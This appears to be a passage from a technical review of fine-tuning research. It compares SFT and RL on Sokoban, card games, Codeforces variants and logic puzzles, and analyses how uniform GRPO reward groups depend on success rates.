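To test whether narrow data was the cause, Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on card-game attempts that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Its performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT was at fault rather than the data. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) repeats this inference and attributes the drop to the structure of the training objective. But the experiment varied the attempts while keeping the card rule the same, so it can't show what happens when the rule varies.

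### Lost skill or ignored instruction?

A model that fails under new instructions may have lost the skill, or it may still have it but be ignoring the instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish these explanations in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them.

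The Sokoban training set had 3,981 positions, each paired with a good next move from a search program. All the boards were 6×6 with one box. The solutions were "answer-only", meaning they gave the move without any reasoning. The prompts always used the names Up, Down, Left and Right for the moves. The tests replaced these names with the letters A to D, the numbers 1 to 4, or a mixture of symbols in which \* meant up and M meant right. For the card game, Lin and colleagues made J, Q and K all count as 5 or all as 7. Unlike Chu and colleagues' test, this changed the rule without introducing larger numbers.

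The original failure reappeared. During SFT, success under the new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, except for Qwen on the card game.

Lin and colleagues then measured validity, the share of responses that obey the new instructions, whether or not they solve the problem. A Sokoban response is valid if it uses one of the new names for a move. A card response is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and contains a legal equation. Validity was high early in SFT but dropped quickly. The models could follow the new instructions at first, and further training on the fixed prompt made them stop doing so.

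To test whether the invalid responses would otherwise have been good, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment", which shows the model the new instructions but scores its responses by the old ones. Suppose the best move is to the left and the prompt says that 3 means left. If the model answers "Left" instead of "3", the ordinary test marks it wrong and the fake environment marks it right. Together, the two scores distinguish three cases.

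| The model's behaviour | Score with new instructions | Score in the fake environment |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the new instructions and solves the problem | High | Near zero |
| Ignores the new instructions but can solve the problem | Near zero | High |
| Can no longer solve the problem | Low | Low |

On Sokoban, answer-only Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original names, none with any of the three sets of new names, and 93% in the fake environment. Llama scored 92%, zero and 90%. On the card game, Llama scored 71% under the training rule, zero under both new rules and 68% in the fake environment. In all three cases, the model had kept almost all of its skill but was ignoring the instruction.

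Qwen behaved differently on the card game, scoring 61% under the training rule and 23% and 25% under the new ones, but only 1% in the fake environment. It almost never solved a hand using the old values, so ignoring the new rule can't explain most of its losses. It may have applied the new values and then struggled with the unfamiliar sums.

A further experiment supports the idea that SFT had removed an existing habit. Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's parameters away from their original values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success on Sokoban with renamed moves rose from zero to between 48% and 67%, and its score in the fake environment fell from 83% to zero. However, its success with the original names also fell, from 92% to 77%.

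Tests that only rephrase an instruction would miss this failure. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) used one fixed instruction to fine-tune Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with ten paraphrases of it. The standard deviation of the ranking score across paraphrases fell by 67% to 71% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 54% to 57% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no reliable change.

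Fixed instructions made the smaller models more consistent here, probably at least partly because every paraphrase asked for the same judgement and the same two labels. A model that ignored its instruction would be perfectly consistent on this test but would score zero when the moves in Sokoban were renamed. Choi did not identify the mechanism, so the smaller models may instead have become better at recognising the task in any wording.

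### Making the instruction matter

If the models ignored the instructions because the instructions never varied, varying them should help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words, used them as the names of the moves, and stated in the prompt what each one meant, so the model could no longer predict the right word from the board alone. For the card game, they trained on several rules, such as counting all face cards as 8, or counting J as 7, Q as 8 and K as 9.

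They also trained on written reasoning (chain of thought) instead of bare answers. To produce the reasoning, they trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each game with RL, sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the correct ones. The tables give success rates in per cent, and "Varied" means varied prompts. The RL models had a warm-up of ten SFT steps on written reasoning.

| Sokoban | Original task | Renamed moves: letters / numbers / symbols | 10×10 board | Two boxes | 10×10 board, two boxes | Fake |
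|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers | 98 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| Qwen, answers, varied | 91 | 92 / 89 / 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 100 | 73 / 80 / 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen, reasoning, varied | 100 | 97 / 98 / 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 90 | 76 / 69 / 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama, answers | 92 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 | 30 | 8 | 90 |
| Llama, answers, varied | 91 | 89 / 91 / 85 | 47 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
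| Llama, reasoning | 99 | 32 / 43 / 21 | 60 | 58 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama, reasoning, varied | 99 | 95 / 95 / 99 | 67 | 58 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 43 | 18 / 28 / 10 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

| Card game | J, Q, K = 10 | All = 5 | All = 7 | 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers | 61 | 23 | 25 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen, answers, varied | 78 | 71 | 70 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
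| Qwen, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 26 | 0 |
| Qwen, reasoning, varied | 96 | 93 | 93 | 89 | 84 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 93 | 80 | 87 | 80 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| Llama, answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 68 |
| Llama, answers, varied | 82 | 64 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 86 | 80 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama, reasoning, varied | 97 | 93 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 92 | 87 | 83 | 76 | 65 | 37 | 0 |

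Varying the prompts alone raised success with renamed moves from zero to between 84% and 92%, and the fake-environment scores on Sokoban fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the fixed prompt caused the failure, because the loss function was unchanged from ordinary SFT. The Sokoban result is easier to interpret than the card result because renaming the moves doesn't change the puzzle. Changing the card values also gives the model practice with different sums, which may be why Qwen improved on the card game even though it had not been ignoring the rule.

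Varied prompts did not help with harder problems. Qwen's success on the larger board fell from 64% to 53%, and both models still failed almost every hand with five cards or with numbers from 14 to 19. Varied prompts also helped little with the rule that Chu and colleagues had used, in which J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13. Qwen went from 6% to 7% and Llama from zero to 6%. The original card test therefore required models to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as follow a new rule, and improving their rule-following was not enough for them to pass it.

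Written reasoning raised both models to 86% there. It also brought them to about 90% or higher when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, even though the training prompts never varied. Reasoning may have helped so much because it lets a model write down what each card is worth before calculating. The same approach was less reliable on Sokoban. Llama still solved only 21% to 43% of the puzzles with renamed moves, and its 32% in the fake environment shows that it often kept using the old names. When training combined reasoning with varied prompts, both models solved at least 95%.

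### How much of "SFT memorizes" survives

The Sokoban models didn't memorise in Chu and colleagues' sense of producing near-exact copies of training examples. Answer-only Qwen trained only on 6×6 boards but solved 64% of the puzzles on 10×10 boards, so it can't have been recalling stored positions. It had learned a skill that worked on new puzzles, along with a fixed set of names for the moves.

Lin and colleagues also don't address part of the original evidence. In one of the image tests, Chu and colleagues trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. Success fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with more SFT and rose to 41.2% with RL. The instructions stayed the same, so the model can't have caused this gap by ignoring a change in them. However, SFT did poorly even on the image version of the training task, where no run got much beyond 30% under any of the settings tried. The gap on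 red cards may therefore come from a general failure to learn to recognise cards.

The evidence that SFT can match RL is weaker than the evidence that models ignored their instructions. Llama's RL model solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, so beating it means little. The Sokoban reward also counted a move as correct only if it matched the search program's, so an equally good alternative earned almost nothing, which removed one of RL's main advantages over imitation. The written reasoning came from a model trained with RL, so the best SFT results depended on RL having already succeeded elsewhere. On five-card hands, Llama did better with RL (37%) than with any form of SFT.

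Both studies used small models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and each covered only two tasks. Later work, including *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, extends the dispute to broader reasoning tasks. The most important gap for understanding how SFT affects later RL is that Lin and colleagues did not start RL from the answer-only models. If RL had used renamed moves, those models would have failed every attempt, and GRPO would have had no successes to reward. They would have earned high rewards with the original names, but without needing the instruction.

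RL can also make a model depend on a fixed prompt. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, used RL to train small language models on text-based tasks such as tidying a house. When the prompt had the same format as in training, two models with 78 million and 780 million parameters succeeded at the household task more than 90% of the time. Success dropped markedly when the same information appeared in another format, such as a different order or between tags. Both models are old and tiny by current standards.

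In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in mathematical reasoning and connected it to the stability of RL. They trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using either a single prompt template or a mix of 13 or 35. Performance collapsed later with the mixed templates. The templates specified different formats, such as putting the reasoning between certain tags or checking the work in a separate passage, and each had its own reward for following its format. Without those rewards, the models did not follow the varied instructions and their performance still collapsed early.

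## How does a fine-tuned model behave on variants of its training questions?

Changing the question itself, rather than only the instructions around it, tests how widely a model can apply a solution it has learned. The most detailed results come from *The Generalization Spectrum*, in which the benefit of SFT extended to the same problem in another programming language but disappeared when the problem was given a new story. In studies of mathematics and logic puzzles, however, some fine-tuned models got better at new and altered questions even as they memorised.

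### Five versions of one problem

The researchers chose 64 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, that Qwen3-4B-Thinking could solve only some of the time. In one of them, a girl crosses a maze with two rows of cells. Cells keep turning from ground to lava and back, and after each change the program must print whether she can still reach the exit. The researchers tested each trained model on the original and on four other versions:

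- The same problem, with the answer in C++ instead of Python.
- The same problem with a new story. The maze becomes two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen, and a maintenance trolley has to reach its depot.
- A different problem of the same type. The maze's partner asks for the smallest number of buses that will take a passenger between two cities.
- An unrelated problem from the same period.

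The version with a new story is the most useful here because the input format, output format and tests stay the same. For both the maze and the railway, a program can count the pairs of blocked cells that face each other across the two rows, directly or diagonally, and print "Yes" if there are none. GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Gemini-3-Pro then solved each rewritten problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original tests.

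### Comparing models at equal recall

The researchers saved checkpoints throughout training and compared SFT and RL models that solved about the same share of the original questions, which they call recall. Without this matching, if an SFT model that solves 90% of the originals does better on the variants than an RL model that solves 50%, it may be because the SFT model learned more during training rather than because it generalises better. Despite its name, recall also counts originals that a model solves by working them out afresh.

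The table shows pass@1, averaged over eight attempts per problem, for checkpoints with a recall of about 0.7. The last row shows the starting model with no further training, given the matching original problem and a worked solution in its prompt.

| Model | Original | C++ | New story | Same type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| After SFT | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
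| After RL (GRPO) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Starting model with solution in prompt | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

SFT nearly doubled the score in C++ but did not change the score with new stories. Its slightly lower scores on the other two sets could be due to chance, since with 64 problems per set the standard error of a score can be almost 0.06.

The last row shows that the new stories were not too hard in themselves. With the original solution in its prompt, the starting model solved 63% of the rewritten problems, about the same share as for the originals. The SFT model solved 69% of the originals but did not apply what it had learned to the new stories.

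Further SFT raised recall but barely improved scores on the variants. After 100 steps, the SFT model had a recall of 0.42 and scored 0.41 in C++ and 0.29 with new stories. By step 1,900, recall had risen by 0.27 and the C++ score by 0.03, while the score with new stories had not risen. At a recall of about 0.4, the RL model scored 0.34 in C++, below the SFT model, and 0.32 with new stories, slightly above it. RL's advantage grew as training continued.

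The training was also unusually repetitive. There were 64 problems and each batch held 64 examples, so every step was a full pass over the data. The SFT model in the table had gone through the same 64 solutions about 1,900 times, whereas developers normally make a few passes over many thousands of examples. The result shows what can happen when training repeats a tiny dataset this many times, but it may overstate the effect of ordinary SFT.

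Most of RL's gain on problems with new stories could reflect better programming in general, rather than a learned ability to recognise an old problem in a new story. RL raised the score on these problems by 0.14, but it also raised the score on unrelated problems by 0.12. Comparing models at equal recall doesn't remove this difference in general ability, because a model that programs better will also solve more of the originals.

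The broad pattern was the same but weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a recall of about 0.5, the score with new stories rose from 0.16 to 0.20 with SFT and to 0.25 with RL. With 256 original problems instead of 64, RL kept a smaller lead with new stories, and the two methods scored about the same on problems of the same type and on unrelated ones. The size of the SFT effect is also uncertain. After 500 steps, the SFT model scored 0.32 with new stories in the main results but 0.14 in a separate comparison of learning rates, at the same learning rate and number of steps.

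### Compile errors and wrong algorithms

The SFT model lost points in C++ and with new stories for different reasons. In C++, many of its programs did not compile. Compile errors averaged 17.6% during SFT and 5.5% during RL, probably because SFT trained the model to reproduce Python text, which interfered with its C++. The model learned this surface habit from the solutions, not from the wording of the questions.

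With new stories, the main problem was the choice of algorithm. GPT-5.2 sorted the failed attempts by their first error. The table counts the attempts in which the model chose an unsuitable kind of algorithm.

| Model | Original story | New story |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 116 | 177 |
| After SFT | 62 | 172 |
| After RL | 44 | 125 |

The new stories made this error more common even for the starting model, so each trained model is best compared with the starting model in the same column. SFT removed 54 such errors with the original stories but only 5 with the new ones, while RL removed 72 and 52 respectively. The SFT model had apparently learned to link each algorithm with a particular story, which is consistent with reliance on a surface cue. However, the counts depend on another language model's judgement, and we can't tell from them which words in the story served as the cue.

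### Whose solutions the model imitates

The researchers also varied the source of the solutions. In one version, SFT used only the starting model's own attempts that passed every test. In another, it used solutions from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. A third method, self-distillation, trained the model on its own rollouts, pulling its token probabilities towards those the same model would give with a reference solution in its prompt. The table compares checkpoints with a recall of about 0.6.

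| Training | C++ | New story | Same type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SFT on the model's own solutions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| SFT on GPT-OSS-20B's solutions | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Self-distillation | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RL (GRPO) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Training on the model's own solutions preserved its general ability far better than training on solutions from other sources. It raised the model's score on unrelated problems from 0.22 to 0.31, and the compile error rate in C++ averaged only 6.8%. All three forms of SFT used the same loss function, so it can't explain the differences between them.

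The differences in scores may be due to how unfamiliar the solutions were to the model. Perplexity measures unfamiliarity as the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token of a text. The model's own solutions had a perplexity of 1.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.77. The reference solutions had a perplexity of 2.51 (a probability of 0.40), and GPT-OSS-20B's had 4.29 (0.23). Scores on almost every variant fell as the solutions became less familiar.

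But the model's own solutions helped much less with new stories. The score was 0.34, only 0.05 above the starting model's, and at a recall of 0.7 it was 0.31. Self-distillation showed the opposite pattern, doing about as well as RL on new stories but falling well below the starting model on problems of the same type and on unrelated ones. A single "generalisation" score would hide this difference. Poor performance on new stories and a loss of general ability might also cause different problems for later RL, since RL often uses questions that are not variants of the SFT questions.

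### The words "right angle"

The triangle test in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* isolates the effect of one phrase, "right angle", whereas a new story changes most of the words in a problem at once. The phrase led models to apply the Pythagorean theorem where it doesn't hold. The paper calls this failure to check a theorem's conditions "premise oversight". It also tracks "misassignment", where a model picks a suitable theorem but applies it to the wrong objects. For example, if a right-angled triangle has a longest side of 5 and another side of 3, a model that gives the third side as $\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2}$ has the right theorem but has treated the longest side as one of the shorter two.

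Ordinary SFT on worked solutions had mixed effects on both scores and error counts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.6% to 23.4% but raised Mistral-7B's from 40.6% to 44.4%. In the eight pairings of model and benchmark, premise errors per 100 answers rose in three, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Misassignments rose in five and fell in three.

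Longer answers account for some of the increases, since they offer more chances to make a mistake. On the LiveBench mathematics test, the Llama model's premise errors rose from 53.8 to 69.6 per 100 answers after ordinary SFT. But its answers nearly doubled in length, from 670 to 1,275 tokens, so it made about a third fewer of these errors per token. Its accuracy also rose, from 35.6% to 45.4%, so the increase in errors per answer is weak evidence of a loss of reasoning ability.

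The paper proposes replacing worked solutions with lessons about theorems. A language model first lists the theorems behind each training solution. For each theorem, it writes a formal definition, the conditions, an explanation, at least two examples and a counterexample. The lesson on similar polygons, for instance, includes two right-angled triangles, one with short sides of 4 and 3 and the other of 8 and 5. They are not similar because only one of the short sides has doubled. Further lessons combine several theorems into a new one. The student model then trains on the lessons, without the original problems and solutions.

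This training raised the Llama model's score on MATH by 8.8 percentage points over the starting model. The largest gain was on GeoQA, a test of geometry problems with diagrams. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, scored 49.5% on it before training, 38.8% after ordinary SFT and 66.9% after the theorem lessons, which were text only. The models also made fewer premise errors after the lessons than after ordinary SFT in seven of the eight comparisons, and equally many in the other. The main exception in accuracy was LiveBench, where the Llama model scored 42.4% after the lessons and 45.4% after ordinary SFT.

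The published examples give some reason to doubt that the lessons worked by teaching sound rules. One lesson derives a theorem from an impossible triangle, in which the line bisecting an angle lies along one of the sides. In an answer marked correct in the paper, the trained model expands a cubic equation incorrectly, then writes a correct factorisation that doesn't follow from its working. These examples may be unrepresentative, and most of the lessons may have been sound. But the lessons may also have helped by changing the style of the Llama model's answers. On the three benchmarks with published lengths, its answers were only about a third to a half as long as those after ordinary SFT. Training on lessons with deliberately false theorems would help to separate the two explanations.

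### Ten examples, right or wrong

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of control on ordinary worked solutions in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten examples for 20 epochs, damaging the examples in various ways. The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH-500 and its average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Ten training examples | MATH-500 | Average |
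|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Worked solutions, right answers | 81.2% | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions, wrong answers | 79.2% | 62.6% |
| Steps in shuffled order | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Garbled characters added | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Solutions to other problems | 48.4% | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 16.8% | 8.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from learning to write solutions in a step-by-step format, since ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics and wrong answers in the training data did almost no harm. The average score over four benchmarks peaked at 65.3% with ten examples per source and never rose above 64.2% with larger sets of up to 2,500 per source.

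Their conclusion is too strong in one respect. The match between a question and its solution mattered as well as the format, even if the final answer did not. Solutions to other problems worked less well than matching ones and left the model below its starting score on MATH-500. The result also depends on the model. DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed at 12.4% on MATH-500 after training on the same ten examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could evidently solve many of the problems already, perhaps partly because it had seen some of them in pretraining.

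Learning a format is superficial, but it differs from relying on a surface cue. A habit of writing out each step applies to every question, however it is worded, so it gives no reason to expect a model to succeed on one version and fail on another. The habit may even help later RL, which needs some early successes to reward. Yang and colleagues varied the training solutions but not the test questions, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the models also picked up harmful cues.

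### Memorised logic puzzles

An earlier study, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), measured memorisation and generalisation in the same models, using puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann claims that Bob is a knave and Bob claims that they are both knights. Bob can't be a knight, because then Ann would be one too and her claim would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead claims that exactly one of them is a knight, then Bob is the knight and Ann is the knave. A model that recognises the puzzle from Ann's statement and repeats the old answer will get the new version wrong.

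Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a memorisation score:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{still solved after a small change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose that early in training, a model solves 40 of its 100 training puzzles, and still solves 10 of those 40 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.4, its consistency is 0.25, and its memorisation score is 0.3. Later it solves all 100, and still solves 50 after the change. Its accuracy is now 1, and its consistency and memorisation score are both 0.5. The memorisation score has risen, but so has the number of puzzles the model solves in both versions, from 10 to 50.

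In experiments by Xie and colleagues, memorising training puzzles did not prevent models from learning to solve new ones. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight islanders, using about 1,000 puzzles of each size (only 200 for two). Memorisation scores on the training set reached about 50% for the hardest puzzles. Yet as training went on, accuracy on new puzzles rose, and the models failed changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved. In a larger run, GPT-4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from close to zero before training. Random guessing would solve one in 256.

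Replacing part of a statement, which alters the puzzle's logic, exposed more memorisation than changing names or the order of the statements. Rewording alone may therefore not reveal reliance on cues. A model that identifies a puzzle by its general appearance can still answer correctly when the names change, because most of the text is familiar, but fail when one important word changes. The models also scored close to zero when the puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. This resembles the failures with renamed moves in Sokoban, although Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause here was the usual association between knights and honesty, which the models could have learned before SFT.

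*Logic-RL* (2025) used the same memorisation score to compare RL with SFT on the model's own shortest correct solution to each puzzle. SFT raised the score quickly and improved accuracy on new puzzles slightly. RL improved accuracy more, while the score barely rose or even fell. In both this study and *The Generalization Spectrum*, training a model on its own solutions was not enough to make it robust to changes in its training questions.

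### Harder variants and unlucky samples

A model can fail a variant for reasons unrelated to memorisation, such as the variant being harder than the original. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, the average Codeforces difficulty rating was 1,706 for the originals, 1,905 for problems of the same type and 2,076 for unrelated problems. The new stories averaged 1,736 by GPT-5's estimate, close to the originals. Comparing one model's scores on the originals and the variants can therefore confuse the effect of difficulty with that of memorisation. Comparing the trained model with the starting model on the same variants largely avoids this problem.

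Chance can also produce a positive memorisation score. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and has an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, original or altered. Out of 100 puzzles, it will solve about 80, and it will solve about 64 of those again after they are altered. The other 16 give it a memorisation score of 0.16. Xie and colleagues also computed the score on puzzles outside the training set as a baseline. The score was lower there, so chance can't explain the whole result.

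Several benchmarks count a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate mathematics problems with randomised versions, calls this effective accuracy. This requirement lowers scores even when the wording has no effect. For example, a model with a 90% chance of answering each of three versions correctly will get all three right only 73% of the time. In *VAR-MATH* (2025), Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a model trained with RL, fell from 73.9% on the original problems to 57.0% under a strict score of this kind. It got 72.0% under a looser score, so nearly all of the fall came from requiring consistency. Other 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL also dropped sharply under the strict score, so RL does not guarantee consistency either.

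A model may answer a paraphrase differently by chance, so researchers need to test each version several times to isolate the effect of wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, averaged over many models, 15% to 30% of benchmark questions received at least two different answers across paraphrases. That figure doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the wording. *DynaMath* (2024), which tests models on mathematics problems with images, measures repetition consistency, or how often the answer stays the same when a model gets the same version of a question several times. It also reports average and worst-case accuracy over ten versions.

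### Repeated attempts at reworded problems

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, used repeated sampling to test fine-tuned models on paraphrased problems. They trained Qwen3-4B on 45,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B on 90,000 such problems, and DeepSeek-Math-7B on a mixture with shorter solutions, for three epochs each. Then they took 100 competition problems, wrote three paraphrases of each and sampled 16 attempts per paraphrase. A paraphrase counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Of the problems a model solves in at least one paraphrase, fragility is the share it does not solve in all three.

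| Model | Solved in at least one wording | Solved in all three | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before SFT | 53% | 26% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 75% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B before SFT | 55% | 33% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 81% | 65% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B before SFT | 22% | 5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B after SFT | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B after DeepSeek's own SFT and RL | 45% | 20% | 56% |

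SFT on a large and varied set of problems made all three models less fragile, which is some of the best evidence against the claim that SFT generally makes models inconsistent. DeepSeek's RL model was no less fragile than the fine-tuned one, but it started from DeepSeek's own SFT checkpoint, so comparing the two rows doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

However, fragility depends heavily on accuracy. A model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording, has a 56% chance of solving any one paraphrase in 16 attempts, an 18% chance of solving all three and a 91% chance of solving at least one. Its fragility is 81%, even though the wording doesn't affect its success. If its chance of success rises to 30% per attempt, its fragility falls to about 1%. Some of the improvement after SFT must therefore come from higher accuracy. A better measure would compare the success rates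 for each wording, because a difference as large as 15 successes out of 16 in one wording and one out of 16 in another is very unlikely to be chance.

Li and colleagues also sampled 48 attempts at each problem in its original wording. SFT's effect on the variety of answers differed between models. Qwen3-4B's most common answer rose from 20% of its attempts to 37% after SFT, and its average number of different answers fell from 26 to 8. DeepSeek-Math-7B's most common answer also became slightly more frequent, but its average number of different answers rose from 14 to 29.

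The 100 test problems were not variants of the training problems, so a model could pass this test and still depend on the wording of its training problems. Li and colleagues trained some models on only 200 problems for 10 or 20 epochs, which should make them prone to this dependence. They checked those models for signs of having seen the problems before, such as a higher probability for the known answers, and found only weak signs. They did not test the models with repeated attempts at reworded training problems.

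## How could memorised cues make reinforcement learning unstable?

A model that relies on surface cues may succeed on nearly every rollout when a prompt's wording is familiar and fail on nearly every one when it isn't, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. The arithmetic is sound, but the experimental support is limited. The most detailed study of GRPO after long SFT measured entropy instead of reliance on cues, and several of its results don't fit the idea that the training signal simply vanished.

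### The chance of a uniform group

Suppose a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In a group of $g$ rollouts, all succeed with probability $p^g$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^g$. The chance of a uniform group, in which every rollout gets the same reward, is therefore

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^g + (1-p)^g$$

When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. With eight rollouts, the chance of this is under 1% if the model solves the question half the time, 43% if it solves it 10% of the time, and 85% if it solves it 2% of the time.

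A second formula gives the average size of the signal. If $S$ of the $g$ rollouts succeed, the mean reward is $\bar r = S/g$ and the variance of the rewards within the group is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. Over many groups, $\bar r$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/g$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r(1-\bar r)] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{g} = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

This is the expected variance of the advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. The division gives every mixed group an advantage variance of 1, so the average variance after division equals the share of mixed groups.

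Both formulas apply to one question at a time. Using a model's average accuracy in them overstates the signal if the model is much more accurate on some questions than on others.

### Two models with equal accuracy

Consider a cue-following model that solves a problem 95% of the time in its familiar wording and 2% of the time in a variant. A steadier model solves both versions 48.5% of the time. With groups of eight:

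| Model and wording | All succeed | All fail | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-following model, familiar wording | 66.3% | almost never | 33.7% |
| Cue-following model, variant | almost never | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Steadier model, either wording | 0.3% | 0.5% | 99.2% |

If RL uses the two wordings equally often, both models have an average accuracy of 48.5%. But only about 24% of the cue-following model's groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, compared with 99% of the steadier model's. Before the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, their expected variance is 0.029 for the cue-following model and 0.219 for the steadier one.

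The example works only if success rates are extreme. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, the fine-tuned model solved 69% of the original problems and 29% of those with new stories. If its success rate had been the same on every problem within each set, only 5% of its groups on the originals and 6% on the new stories would have been uniform. The real shares were probably higher, because success rates differ between problems, but a large gap between wordings doesn't by itself remove the signal.

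Developers can also discard uniform groups and draw more questions until the batch is full. This method, called dynamic sampling, comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The cue-following model would need about four questions for every usable group, so training takes more compute, but the model still has something to learn from.

### Updates that depend on one rollout

The mixed groups that remain can be noisy. On the variant, 93% of the cue-following model's mixed groups contain exactly one success. That success has an advantage of +2.65, which gives it as much weight as all seven failures together.

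A correct answer may be luck. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 50 and the model guesses at random, it will be right 2% of the time. GRPO would then reinforce the text that led up to each lucky guess.

The amount of signal also varies a lot from step to step. In a batch with 64 groups on variants, the cue-following model averages about 10 successes in 512 rollouts, with a standard deviation of about 3. One step might have 6 successes and the next 15. The steadier model would average 248 successes with a standard deviation of 11, which is much smaller relative to the average.

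When a prompt uses the familiar wording, a group with both correct and incorrect answers usually has only one incorrect answer, which receives an advantage of −2.65. If the model tries a different method and makes a mistake, GRPO penalises that attempt heavily and slightly rewards the seven answers that repeat the memorised solution. This could strengthen the memorised habit.

However, rare successes can also fix the problem. In the triangle example, a model might succeed on a misleading question because it checked the angle instead of following the phrase "right angle". GRPO would strongly reward that rollout. If this raised the success rate from 2% to 10%, the share of mixed groups would rise from 15% to 57%. Training would then start slowly and speed up, without collapsing.

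The outcome also depends on which questions RL uses. If they all have the familiar wording, rewards will be high and steady, and nothing will push the model to stop using the cue. Training will look stable even though the model is learning little.

### Rewording questions during RL

Some evidence suggests that wording affects how often groups are mixed. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4-Turbo to write three paraphrases of each training problem, then pooled eight rollouts on each of the four wordings into one group of 32. Before training, pooling cut the share of uniform groups by 18.6% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and by 13.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

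Some of this reduction must come from the larger group. If a model solves a question 5% of the time in every wording, 66% of groups of eight will be uniform, but only 19% of groups of 32. Le and colleagues' method still did better than ordinary GRPO with 32 rollouts per question on two years of AIME problems, so rewording probably adds something beyond group size. But that comparison measured pass@32, not the share of uniform groups.

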